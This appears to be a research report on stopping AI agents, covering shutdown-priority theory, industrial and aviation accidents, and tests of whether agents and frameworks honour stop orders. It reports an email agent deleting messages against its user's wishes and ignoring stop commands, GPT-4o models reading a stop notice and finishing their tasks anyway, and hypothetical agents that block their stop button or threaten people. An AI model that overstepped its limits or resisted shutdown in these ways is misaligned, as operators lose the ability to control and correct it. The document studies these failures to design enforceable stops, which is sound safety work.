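Their solution is lexical priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the person's instruction to shut down or keep running, and considers the task only to choose among options that tie. No number of refunds can outweigh an instruction to stop. The rule also gives the agent no reason to shut itself down when the person wants it to keep running.

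Benavoli and colleagues think designers should build this ranking into the agent because it is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. If the examples don't record whether the person had ordered a stop, the agent learns only whether people usually want it on or off, and applies that preference regardless of any stop order.

Strict priority works badly for duties vaguer than the duty to shut down. If "do not kill" outranked everything else, a robot might refuse to drive to get coffee, because driving always carries a small risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the duty to shut down is easier to apply because the instruction is fairly clear and engineers can work out its consequences beforehand. For example, when someone switches off an aircraft's autopilot, a qualified pilot takes over. A system without a human operator can go into a fail-safe state.

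The argument therefore depends on people having built surroundings that can cope with a stop, as designers of factory machines must. The ranking also has a gap, because Benavoli and colleagues would place both "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" at the top without saying which comes first. If "do not kill" came first and the agent had to estimate whether stopping might kill someone, it would be doing a merits check again.

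### Five ranked objectives and a planner that ignores its button

Nayebi scores the agent separately on five objectives, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. He proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, an agent that maximizes the combined score will always wait for the human's decision, leave the switch working, and tell the truth.

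The proof assumes that the task score has a fixed maximum, since an unlimited score could outweigh anything. It also assumes that the agent has the correct scores and maximizes them perfectly. In practice an agent would have to learn the scores from data, and Nayebi shows that the possible rate of failure then rises in proportion to the errors in its learning and planning. In the single round, the agent loses points whenever it acts without waiting. If applied literally, this penalty would make the refund agent ask permission for every refund.

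The theorem for longer tasks has a stricter condition, which limits how much the agent can care about the future. Nayebi's definitions imply that the agent must value a point in the next round at less than a ninth of a point now. An agent that short-sighted would have trouble planning a long task and little reason to resist being stopped before finishing one.

Nayebi also assumes that any new agent the first one creates inherits the same five objectives. He proves that if an attacker can rewrite the agent, no general procedure can determine for every altered agent whether it will ever misbehave, although people can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. This result is a reason to keep a way of stopping the agent that doesn't rely on its objectives.

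*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that plans with a deliberately inaccurate model of the world. In the model, people can press the stop button, but pressing it has no effect on the agent. The agent finds the best action in the model and takes that action in the real world. Once someone presses the real button, a separate mechanism makes the agent do nothing. The agent has no direct reason to protect itself from the button, because its plans succeed in the model whether or not anyone presses it. The mechanism also stops the agent after a set time, or if the agent's predicted ability to achieve its goals rises above a limit.

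An agent may still have indirect reasons to interfere with its stop button. Holtman imagines an agent that wants to make paperclips and plans to threaten people until they help. The threats may work better if it first blocks access to the button. The agent could also damage the mechanism by accident, because it has learned something false about the world or is trying out a random action. Holtman concludes that no single mechanism removes all the risk, and recommends using several along with human oversight.

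An agent that plans as though nobody could stop it also has no reason to prepare for a stop, for example by keeping its database edits short. Holtman suggests that a more advanced version could switch to a prepared shutdown routine instead of doing nothing. Its designers would then decide in advance how it should stop, much as the ISO standard requires for a machine.

### Choosing how to stop

An agent that defers reliably can still leave people worse off. Nayebi proves that neither deference nor benefit to people guarantees the other, since an obedient agent can carry out a harmful plan that a person has approved. To show that his agent would do good on balance, he borrows three conditions from Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, who studied how shutdown could also avoid harm to the user:

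- **Obedience:** the agent really does shut down when the person tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** the person orders a stop whenever she has reason to expect a worse result from continuing than from stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting down at the outset does no harm on average.

None of these conditions requires the agent to decide whether an order is wise. The person makes that judgement, and someone has to make sure beforehand that stopping is acceptable. This demands a lot of the person, because an operator who isn't watching the accounts fails the vigilance condition however obedient the agent is.

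The agent's judgement could still help with how to stop. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is constructing a building when someone presses its stop button. Letting go of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down everything it has started may require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days. The agent probably knows better than the person at the button what each machine is doing.

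But if an agent can choose how to stop, it may be able to avoid stopping. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent required to dispose of dangerous materials before shutting down could follow the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose. It might keep finding more materials to dispose of. They see the same danger in telling an agent to preserve its ability to shut down no matter what, because it could waste resources checking that ability again and again.

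The shop can get most of the benefit by keeping the five-second deadline of a category 1 stop and letting the refund agent choose whether to finish its current edit or undo it. The agent may not start anything new. It is well placed to make this small decision, and a bad choice can damage one record and perhaps cost the shop one refund.

The agent can also use its last message to pass on what it knows, such as that the warehouse has logged the parcels. The operator can then restart it, but she should first check the warehouse records herself, because an agent that has misread the returns policy may have misread those too.

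A veto would have to be very accurate to improve on this. Suppose a needless stop costs the shop $300 in complaints and lost business, and a needed stop that the agent refuses costs $9,000 before someone finds another way to halt the agent. The agent would have to block 30 needless stops for every needed one it blocked to break even. Milli and colleagues' result suggests that an agent with a good enough model could manage this. But the shop would have to know beforehand that the model was good enough, and an operator usually orders a stop because she has begun to doubt the model.

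The risks are different if stopping the agent can do serious harm before anyone can restart it, as it might if the agent monitors a patient overnight. Even then, something other than the agent could confirm that a replacement is ready.

The theoretical work therefore gives little support to having the agent judge whether a stop order is justified. It gives better support to letting the agent choose among a few approved ways of stopping within a fixed time.

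### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes between disagreeing with a stop order and resisting it. Claude may object, and may decline to do work it considers wrong, but it should not express disagreement through deception or sabotage, or by resisting shutdown or retraining. Anthropic argues that people can't yet verify a model's motives and judgement well enough to allow exceptions.

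The constitution applies this even if Claude has strong evidence that the people controlling it have no right to do so, for example because someone has stolen the model. Claude should then stop helping and become passive, but still generally not resist shutdown. A model that follows this rule won't protect a business from forged stop orders, so the shop's gate would have to check the operator's signature before the order reached the agent.

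OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company wants its more capable models to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. An explicit stop order from an authorized person leaves a model little to judge except how to carry it out.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, comes closest to lexical priority. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and it requires models to accept shutdown. At publication, Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models, and it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

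## When stopping is itself dangerous

The refund agent is easy to stop because customers can wait for their money. Other systems are much harder to stop safely, and they are the best argument for checking a stop order before carrying it out.

Turning everything off can leave an aircraft in flight or a chemical reactor in more danger than before. The aircraft needs to keep moving to stay up. The reaction inside the reactor keeps producing heat, so the pumps that remove the heat have to keep running. A factory press, by contrast, is dangerous because it moves, so almost any stop reduces the risk, and the factory can let anyone nearby order one.

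The person who orders the stop may be frightened, mistaken, or unaware of what the system is doing. A gate that checked the system's state could block the order, or delay it until stopping was safe. Whether such a gate would help depends on what goes wrong when people stop dangerous systems.

### Why a chemical plant shuts down in sequence

Suppose a reactor combines two liquids that give off heat as they react. A pump slowly feeds one into the other, a stirrer keeps them mixed, and cold water flowing around the reactor carries the heat away. A safe shutdown might take five steps.

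1. The operators close the feed valve so that no more of the first liquid enters.
2. They keep the stirrer and the cooling water running while the liquid already in the vessel finishes reacting and cools.
3. They lower the pressure gradually, sending the gas to equipment that burns it or washes out the toxic part.
4. They drain the vessel or fill the space above the liquid with nitrogen, so that air cannot get in and form an explosive mixture.
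5. They turn off the stirrer and the cooling water.

Cutting the power to everything at once stops the feed, but it also stops the cooling while the liquid in the vessel is still reacting. As a rule of thumb, a reaction doubles in speed with every 10°C rise, so a vessel that warms by 50°C produces heat about 32 times as fast. The liquid may boil, and the pressure may rise until a relief valve opens or the vessel bursts. Perez lists the possible results as a runaway reaction, excessive pressure, and a release of toxic or flammable gas. Stopping the stirrer is also dangerous, because the liquids can separate and then react all at once when someone turns it back on.

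Stopping a chemical batch partway through caused a disaster near Seveso in northern Italy on 10 July 1976. Workers stopped the batch because the plant was closing for the weekend. They turned off the heating and the stirrer and left without cooling the vessel. Heat stored in its upper walls probably warmed the surface of the liquid until a runaway reaction began. More than six hours after the workers stopped the batch, a safety disc burst and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, over nearby homes. The disaster led to the first European directive on major industrial accidents.

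A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Immediately after the control rods drop, radioactive decay in the fuel gives off 6% to 7% of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a large reactor. At Fukushima in March 2011, the three reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the backup power for their cooling, and all three cores melted. Blocking the shutdown would have made the accident far worse, because the reactors would have lost their cooling at full power.

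In all these plants, engineers can work out how to stop long before anyone needs to, so the operator decides only whether to start the sequence. American law makes a similar division for dangerous workplaces. When a federal court halts work that poses an imminent danger, the employer does not get to decide whether to stop, but the statute that Perez cites allows it time to stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

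Changes to a shutdown sequence need strict checks, because an attacker could use them to make a shutdown fail. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A safety gate on changes to those controllers wouldn't delay an operator who needed to shut the plant down.

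### Two crews that shut down the wrong engine

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, so shutting down a failing engine is normally safe if the crew identifies it correctly. On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 from London to Belfast was climbing through 28,300 feet when a fan blade broke in its left engine. The crew felt heavy vibration and smelled burning. The official British investigation, *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), reconstructed what they did next.

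The captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, and the first officer replied, "It's the le... It's the right one." Nineteen seconds after the vibration began, the captain told him to throttle back the right engine, which was working normally. The shaking stopped within a second or two, probably because the crew had just disconnected the automatic throttle, which allowed the damaged left engine to settle. It looked to them as if they had found the fault, and the FAA's *British Midland Flight 92, G-OBME* notes that the end of the vibration reinforced their mistake.

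The captain ordered the first officer to shut down the right engine 43 seconds after the vibration began, then suggested waiting to see what happened. Radio calls interrupted the checklist, and the crew cut the fuel after 2 minutes and 7 seconds. The damaged left engine ran well enough for most of the descent but lost power 2.4 nautical miles (4.4 km) from the runway at East Midlands Airport. The crew could not restart the right engine. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth, beside the M1 motorway, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

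Trimble concluded that the crew had reacted prematurely and had not taken in what the engine instruments showed. But almost two minutes passed between throttling back the right engine and cutting its fuel, so waiting longer would not necessarily have helped the pilots, who needed better evidence. The left engine's vibration gauge stayed at its maximum for several minutes, and many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen flames or sparks from that engine. The captain told the passengers that the right engine was at fault, but nobody told the pilots what people in the cabin had seen.

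Airline procedures guard against shutting down the wrong engine. Before one pilot cuts the fuel to a failed engine, the other has to agree that it is the correct one, which takes a few seconds.

The crew of TransAsia flight 235 did not follow it on 4 February 2015. Their ATR 72 had just taken off from Taipei when an electrical fault feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air so that it gave no thrust. The official Taiwanese report, the Aviation Safety Council's *TransAsia Airways Flight GE235* (2016), describes the sequence of events.

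| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:52:38 | At 1,200 feet, the right propeller begins to feather |
| 10:52:43 | The flying pilot says he will pull back the left engine; the other pilot says "wait a second cross check", but he has already reduced its power |
| About 10:53:07 | The other pilot confirms that the right engine has failed |
| 10:53:24 | The crew cuts the fuel to the left engine |
| 10:54:09 | The flying pilot calls for a restart |
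| 10:54:35 | The left wing hits a taxi on an overpass |

The aircraft crashed into a river, and 43 of the 58 people on board died. In *Spurious Autofeather*, a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation, Lacagnina (2017) reports that the aircraft could easily have climbed and returned to land on one engine. A restart takes 25 to 30 seconds, and the crew began one about 25 seconds before impact.

The second pilot identified the failed engine correctly, but the first had already broken procedure by reducing power before they agreed which engine had failed. A lock that required both pilots to select the same engine might have saved the flight. It would be reasonable because waiting five seconds to shut down an engine that has already lost thrust usually does little harm, while undoing the wrong shutdown takes half a minute.

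An operator running ten copies of the refund agent could also stop the wrong one. The stop screen could show each copy's name and latest refunds, which would help her choose without slowing her down. If she still wasn't sure, she could stop all ten.

### A burning locomotive at Lac-Mégantic

On the night of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood unattended on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, when its lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put out the fire by using the emergency fuel cutoff, and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both actions followed the railway's instructions.

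The locomotive's engine had also powered the air-brake compressor. Holding the train on the slope took about 146,700 pounds of braking force. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and Main-Track Derailment* (2014), the hand brakes supplied only 48,600 pounds, and the locomotives' air brakes supplied another 215,500. With the engine off, the air slowly leaked out. After about an hour, the total braking force had fallen to 146,000 pounds, and the train began to roll. It ran 7.2 miles (11.6 km) downhill, reached 65 mph (105 km/h) and derailed in the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings.

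A gate with information about the brakes might have blocked the fuel cutoff, but the fire would then have kept burning at the head of a train full of oil. If a gate had required approval from the railway's traffic controller, he would probably have given it. He had experience securing trains at Nantes and knew that no locomotive was still running, but he assumed that the train had enough hand brakes set to hold it.

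Several preparations could have made the same shutdown safe. The driver had set seven hand brakes, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that the train needed 18 to 26 to stay in place without air pressure. Someone could have started another locomotive to maintain the air pressure, but the employee the railway sent to meet the firefighters had no experience operating locomotives. Switching off the breakers would normally have applied the brakes on the whole train, but the wiring of the safety device prevented this.

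One automatic protection failed because the leak was slow. The brakes on the cars would have applied if the pressure had dropped by about 3 pounds per square inch each minute, but it dropped by only about 1. Everything looked safe when the firefighters left. Whoever stops a system that other equipment depends on should therefore keep checking that equipment after the shutdown.

### The Cruise car that moved again

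On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her. It stopped, then moved again about a twentieth of a second later because its software was designed to pull over after a collision. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

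Koopman (2024) reconstructed these events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from reports that Cruise had commissioned. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and failed to recognize that the pedestrian was under the car. The car stopped the second time because the software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel also put the dragging at about 20 feet in its investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

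The extra injuries came from the software's attempt to reach a better stopping place, known in the industry as a "minimal risk condition", not from the first stop. Koopman points out that despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over was the wrong response with someone trapped under the car, though it makes sense after an ordinary breakdown, and Cruise had faced criticism for cars that blocked traffic.

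Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their guidance before moving. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles because their software could pull a car over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was (Insurance Journal, 2023).

The crash shows the risk of letting an agent choose how to stop, since an agent that has misunderstood the situation may also choose the wrong way of stopping. After an unexpected event, the agent should normally stay still and need outside approval to do anything more, just as a factory machine needs a separate command to restart. Designers would have to identify exceptions in advance, such as a car that has stopped on a level crossing.

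### Cutting the fuel near the ground

On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. In a preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau said the flight recorder showed both engines' fuel switches going from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart, a few seconds after liftoff. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The switches returned to "run" within about 14 seconds and the engines began to restart, but the recording ended roughly 30 seconds after the first cutoff.

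The preliminary report did not establish who or what moved the switches, so it cannot show which safeguard would have prevented the crash. A pilot already has to lift each switch before moving it. Like a collar around an emergency stop button, this mechanical guard helps prevent accidental movement but does not block a deliberate action.

Software that blocked cutoff commands near the ground would be a stronger safeguard. Losing both engines there leaves almost no time to restart them. Pilots are also generally trained to climb to a safe height, often 400 feet, before dealing with an engine fire. An airliner usually passes that height within seconds of takeoff, so a block that ended there would rarely delay a necessary shutdown in the air.

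The block would be dangerous on the ground. After an abandoned takeoff or a crash landing, the crew may need to cut the fuel immediately to limit a fire while passengers escape. The software would have to detect whether the aircraft was flying, and the Warsaw accident showed that an interlock can delay a control that pilots need on landing. The block could also interfere with a restart, because pilots following Boeing's procedure for a loss of thrust in both engines begin by moving both fuel switches to "cutoff" and then back to "run".

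A narrower block could apply to cutoff commands only when the aircraft was airborne below 400 feet and the engine was running normally. It would have to exempt the separate fire handles, which also cut the fuel. This is one of the better cases for a veto, because the dangerous period is short, a wrong shutdown is likely to be fatal, and a justified one can usually wait. Engineers would still need to show that faulty sensors were very unlikely to keep the block active when the crew needed to cut the fuel.

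### Passenger alarms that only alert the driver

On many modern British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is still at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to a safer place to stop. If there is smoke on board, everyone can walk off at the next platform, but stopping in a tunnel may make it hard for passengers to leave and for firefighters to reach them.

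The driver mainly decides where to stop, and on an underground railway the next station is often only a minute or two away. Under European rules for new trains, the brakes apply automatically if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm within about ten seconds.

Passengers also need to know that someone has received the alarm. On 25 August 2013, smoke and a burning smell entered a London Underground train as it left Holland Park station. A passenger alarm stopped the train with some of its doors still beside the platform. The doors stayed shut for about four minutes, and passengers saw little or no response from the driver. Thirteen passengers, including children, climbed over the barriers between the carriages to reach the platform, according to Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

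The brakes had worked, but people believed they were locked inside a burning train. Similarly, a software operator who pressed a stop button and saw nothing change might cut the power to a whole server when the agent was two seconds from finishing its shutdown. The screen should immediately show that the system has received the order and how long the stop will take.

### When a dangerous stop justifies a check

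These accidents show that stopping can be dangerous, but blocking a stop helps only if continuing is safer, and at Lac-Mégantic it was not. The gate must also detect that a stop is dangerous, and it may have no better information than the people or software that made the mistake.

A check that asks for confirmation is easier to justify than one that can refuse the order. Suppose the shop's operators order 100 stops, and 10 of them are mistakes that cost $300 each. A check that catches half of the mistakes saves $1,500. It also delays the 90 justified stops, and each second of delay costs $7.50 per stop, or $675 in total. The check therefore saves money only if confirmation takes less than about two seconds.

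For an aircraft engine, the same calculation might allow a much longer check. Suppose a wrong shutdown costs $100 million, while each second's delay in a justified one adds $10,000 in damage. A check that catches five wrong shutdowns in every 100 would save $500 million, enough to justify a delay of up to about nine minutes each time. The figures are invented, and an engine fire would change them, but they show why a confirmation step can suit pilots better than factory workers.

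A check that can refuse orders has the same drawback as an agent's veto, since one wrongly refused stop can cost the shop as much as 30 needless stops. A confirmation step avoids this loss because the operator can still go ahead with the stop.

The danger of stopping is therefore a strong reason to plan in advance how a system will stop. A plant's designers can keep the cooling running after a shutdown, and a railway can require enough hand brakes to hold a train without its engine. These measures make a stop safer even if the person ordering it knows little about the system. A veto is worth considering only where preparation cannot make the stop safe and continuing briefly is clearly less dangerous.

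### What takes over from an agent

Suppose a hospital uses one agent to send bills, adjust drug pumps and watch for alarms overnight, and a power company uses another to schedule and control its generators. If either agent makes a serious mistake, someone must be able to stop it, but some of its tasks have to continue. The table shows what might take over those tasks.

| Task | How soon someone needs to take over | What takes over |
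|---|---|---|
| Sending hospital bills | Days | Office staff |
| Adjusting a drug pump | Depends on the drug, sometimes minutes | The pump continues at a rate that a clinician approved, and a nurse checks it |
| Watching for patient alarms | Immediately | Alarms at the bedside and the nurses' station |
| Scheduling tomorrow's generators | Hours | Human planners |
| Balancing power supply and demand | Seconds | Automatic controllers at the power stations, then control-room staff |

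The pump should not simply keep the agent's last setting, because if the agent has misread a dose, that setting may be the reason for the stop. The power company has the same problem if it runs the generators on the agent's last schedule, so it should save a recent schedule that a person has checked to use instead.

The replacement should be running or ready before anyone needs it. But if the hospital applied the rule in *Safe AI Evaluation* too strictly and never stopped the agent until a replacement had taken over, a broken replacement would block the stop. The hospital can avoid much of this risk by testing the replacement before giving the agent control and monitoring the replacement afterwards. If the bedside alarms fail on Tuesday, staff should repair them or watch the patients themselves that day, even if nobody wants to stop the agent until Friday.

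Even so, the agent may sometimes do harm before its replacement is ready. The stop screen could then display a warning that two patients have no working alarm, but still let the person in charge stop the agent. She could send nurses to those patients while it shut down.

A backup can also fail because it shuts down too readily or is difficult to restart. On 9 August 2019, Britain's electricity grid suddenly lost several generators. Automatic equipment disconnected about a million customers to protect the rest of the grid, and their power returned within about an hour. But the disturbance also made dozens of commuter trains shut themselves down. Even with power back, drivers could not restart some of them and had to wait for technicians. The train company had too few technicians, so passengers were stranded for hours.

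Stopping an agent may not repair the damage it has already done. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computers and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent would end the diversion, but the plants might take days to recover. A loss on this scale can happen without an agent, as when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026. The country in Perez's example would need stored water even if the agent were stopped immediately, and delaying the stop would only lengthen the shortage.

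The hospital and the power company could find many of these problems by stopping their agents as a test at a quiet time, with extra staff on duty. The test should last long enough to reveal slow failures, since the brakes at Lac-Mégantic held for about an hour before failing. It would also give staff practice at work that the agent normally does.

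## What AI agent software does when told to stop

Even if a company plans carefully for a stop, its agent can keep going, because the agent's software has to carry out the order. That software runs in a loop. A program sends the conversation so far to a language model, which returns a tool call such as "refund order 1182". The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model, which chooses the next step.

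A stop can act at three places.

| Where the stop acts | What has to work for the effects to cease |
|---|---|
| A message that the model reads | The program delivers the message, and the model notices it and makes no more tool calls |
| A cancellation in the program that runs the model | The program ends the loop, and any tool already running stops too |
| A cut in credentials, network or power | The cut covers every route the agent can use, and no other computer is still working on its requests |

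A message is the easiest to send, since an operator can type it on a phone, but it works only if the model cooperates.

### Deleting emails after "stop"

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an AI agent that manages email and calendars. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions repeated commands to stop. Ahmed's Fortune column *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) reports that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it "like I was defusing a bomb". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue told the agent afterwards that she had to kill every process on the computer.

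The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the program had to compact the conversation, shortening it to fit the amount of text the model can read at once. Compaction removed the instruction to wait for her approval. A restriction that exists only as text in the conversation can be lost this way, but a safety gate outside the conversation would still have held the deletions until she approved them.

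These accounts rest on Yue's own posts, and they don't explain why her messages failed. They may have failed because of how OpenClaw handles messages that arrive while it is working. By default, such a message only guides the current run, and the model doesn't see it until its next step, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. But if the whole message is one of a few dozen listed phrases, such as "stop" or "please stop", the program aborts the run.

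OpenClaw (2026) lengthened that list in a test version numbered 24 February, one day after the database's date for the incident. The new phrases included "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and the program began to accept punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". Before then, the program would probably have passed those words to the model as an ordinary message.

The stop phrase still has to be the entire message. This prevents needless stops when a user writes "please stop sending John reminders", but a user who types "stop, those are my tax receipts" may not trigger the abort. As with the three-second start button, a frightened user may give up. A stop button on the phone's screen would avoid having to guess which messages count as a stop command.

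Aborting the run may also leave programs running in the background. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the user should ask the agent to kill them, so stopping them depends on the model again.

### A notice that models read and ignored

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often models stop mid-task when asked to. Each model had to check a server's disk space, memory, workload and busiest programs, then write a summary. Its only tool ran commands on the server. After the first or second command, Munirathinam inserted a notice telling the model to run no more commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

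Munirathinam tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in a total of 40 runs. In half of the runs, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server could put it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation.

| Where the notice appeared | Runs that stopped | Runs that mentioned the notice |
|---|---|---|
| In a command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| As a message in the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

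On average, the models ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the task. When the notice came as a message, they tended to finish the work and then mention that someone had asked them to stop.

Ignoring the notice in the command output is partly defensible, because attackers plant instructions in text that agents read. An agent that obeyed all of them would be as easy to fool as the one that shut itself down for a stranger. The other result is more worrying, because the models evidently read the message and carried on anyway.

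Models from other companies can behave differently. Munirathinam repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing the notice in the output of the second command, and Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%). GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini mentioned the notice in 19 runs, so in at least three it mentioned the notice and kept working. With only 20 runs, its true stopping rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

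How a model responds before it starts a task is a poor guide to how it responds halfway through. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, the server displayed a notice at login that banned automated access. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 11. A company that tested only responses to the login notice would have chosen GPT-4o-mini, which never stopped mid-task.

Developers have since released newer models, which may do better or worse. The task was also harmless, since the agent only read information. A model might stop more readily if continuing would hurt someone. On the other hand, a health check has only a few steps left, while the refund agent might have 200 orders waiting. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, although Thorstad points to evidence that clearer instructions removed this behaviour in several of them.

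### Taking the decision away from the model

Munirathinam then had the program enforce the stop by searching the result of every tool call for the notice's standard opening line. As soon as the program found that line, it ended the loop without calling the model again. The test used a simulated task and six models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

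The program stopped all 120 runs, and no further tool calls were made. When Munirathinam left the decision to the same models on the same task, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them with Gemini. The models carried out 195 more actions after the notice.

A perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the model had no part in the decision. The test mainly confirms that the method works with the different ways six models call tools. The program also caused no needless stops in 60 runs without a notice, but those runs contained only harmless text. If the shop used this method, a customer who pasted the opening line into a complaint could halt the refund agent. The program should therefore take stop orders from a channel that customers can't write to.

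This method also can't interrupt a tool that is still running, because the program has to receive the tool's result before searching it.

### Cancelled runs that still pay out

Most developers build agents with a framework, a library that runs the agent's loop and offers ways to pause or cancel it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls work in six widely used open-source frameworks. The tests used small fixed programs instead of language models, so a failure could only come from the framework.

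Khan argues that the names and documentation of the controls lead operators to expect four things:

1. While a run waits for a person's approval, none of the actions that the pause is meant to hold takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never happens.
3. A run that resumes after a pause doesn't repeat an action it has already carried out.
4. Once the framework has reported that a run was cancelled or timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

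None of the six frameworks fully met this contract. Khan acknowledges that their developers never formally promised to meet it and that some of the behaviour may be deliberate. But an operator who presses "cancel" will probably assume the fourth expectation holds.

A stop command can fail because of how frameworks run slow tools. Suppose a refund tool takes 40 seconds to check payment records before it sends the money. A framework typically does its own work on one thread, a single sequence of instructions, and switches to another task whenever the current one has to wait. A tool that wasn't written to share the thread would block every other task for those 40 seconds, so the framework runs it on a second thread, a worker thread, and waits for the result.

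If the operator cancels the run after ten seconds, the framework stops waiting and reports that the run has ended. But it generally has no safe way to interrupt the worker thread, which keeps checking records and sends the $450 half a minute later. By then the operator has seen "cancelled" and may have stopped watching.

A timeout can mislead her in the same way. If the shop gives the tool a 30-second limit, the framework may stop waiting and report a timeout, even though the worker thread sends the money at 40 seconds. Someone who believes the report may issue the refund again, and the customer gets $900.

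| Framework | If someone cancels while a tool is running on a worker thread | If the tool exceeds its time limit |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The action still happens | The action happens after the timeout |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | The action still happens | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The action still happens | The action happens after the timeout |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The action still happens | No late action; the framework rejects time limits on tools it can't interrupt |
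| CrewAI | The action still happens | The framework reports the timeout only after the action has happened |
| LangGraph.js | The action still happens, even without a worker thread | The action happens after the timeout |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so for those two Khan tested a limit set by the surrounding program.

Cancellation worked in LangGraph and in Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks when the tool was written to share the main thread, because the framework could then interrupt it at its next pause. Cancellation failed for the same kind of tool in LangGraph.js because JavaScript gives the framework no way to interrupt it. Whether a cancel command stops a tool can therefore depend on how someone wrote that tool, which the operator can't see.

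Developers can avoid some of these failures. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on any tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem before the agent handles any money. A tool can also check for cancellation itself. Khan tried this on Temporal, a system for running long tasks reliably. A tool that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and took no action, while an otherwise identical tool that didn't report back completed its action.

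### Actions during an approval pause

A rejection can also come too late. A model may call several tools at once, and the framework may run them in parallel. All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action paused only the branch that had asked, while an action on a parallel branch went ahead. In one demonstration, a real web request went out about half a second before a scripted operator rejected it.

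Khan also ran four live models in LangGraph on three tasks chosen to provoke this fault. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the run was supposedly waiting for a person. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the fault is probably less common than this rate suggests. On a separate set of simulated customer-service requests, the models mostly made changes one at a time, so the fault rarely had a chance to appear. But a new model might make several changes at once.

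Khan's work shows what the frameworks allow, but much less about how often it happens in businesses. A search of public bug trackers found thirteen user reports of failures like these. Two concerned cancellation, including one about a LlamaIndex program that ran to completion after it had been cancelled. Others may have gone unreported, because a user who sees "cancelled" has little reason to check whether the action happened anyway.

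### A gate that enforces the stop

Khan's repair, called SoundGate, is a safety gate that runs as a separate program outside the framework. It handles each action in four steps.

1. Immediately before a tool acts on the outside world, it asks the gate for permission, giving the identity of the run and a label for the action.
2. The gate checks whether anyone has cancelled the run. If so, it refuses.
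3. If nobody has, the gate refuses any action that it has already released once or that a person has rejected, and holds any that needs approval.
4. The tool acts only if the gate releases the action.

To stop a run, the operator marks it as cancelled in the gate. The worker thread may keep checking payment records for another half a minute, but the gate blocks it from sending the money. Nobody has to find or interrupt the thread, and the block holds regardless of what the model outputs.

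SoundGate prevented every failure that Khan measured in the six frameworks. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action took effect during a pause. On the customer-service tasks, the gate added about one millisecond to each change the agent made and blocked no legitimate changes.

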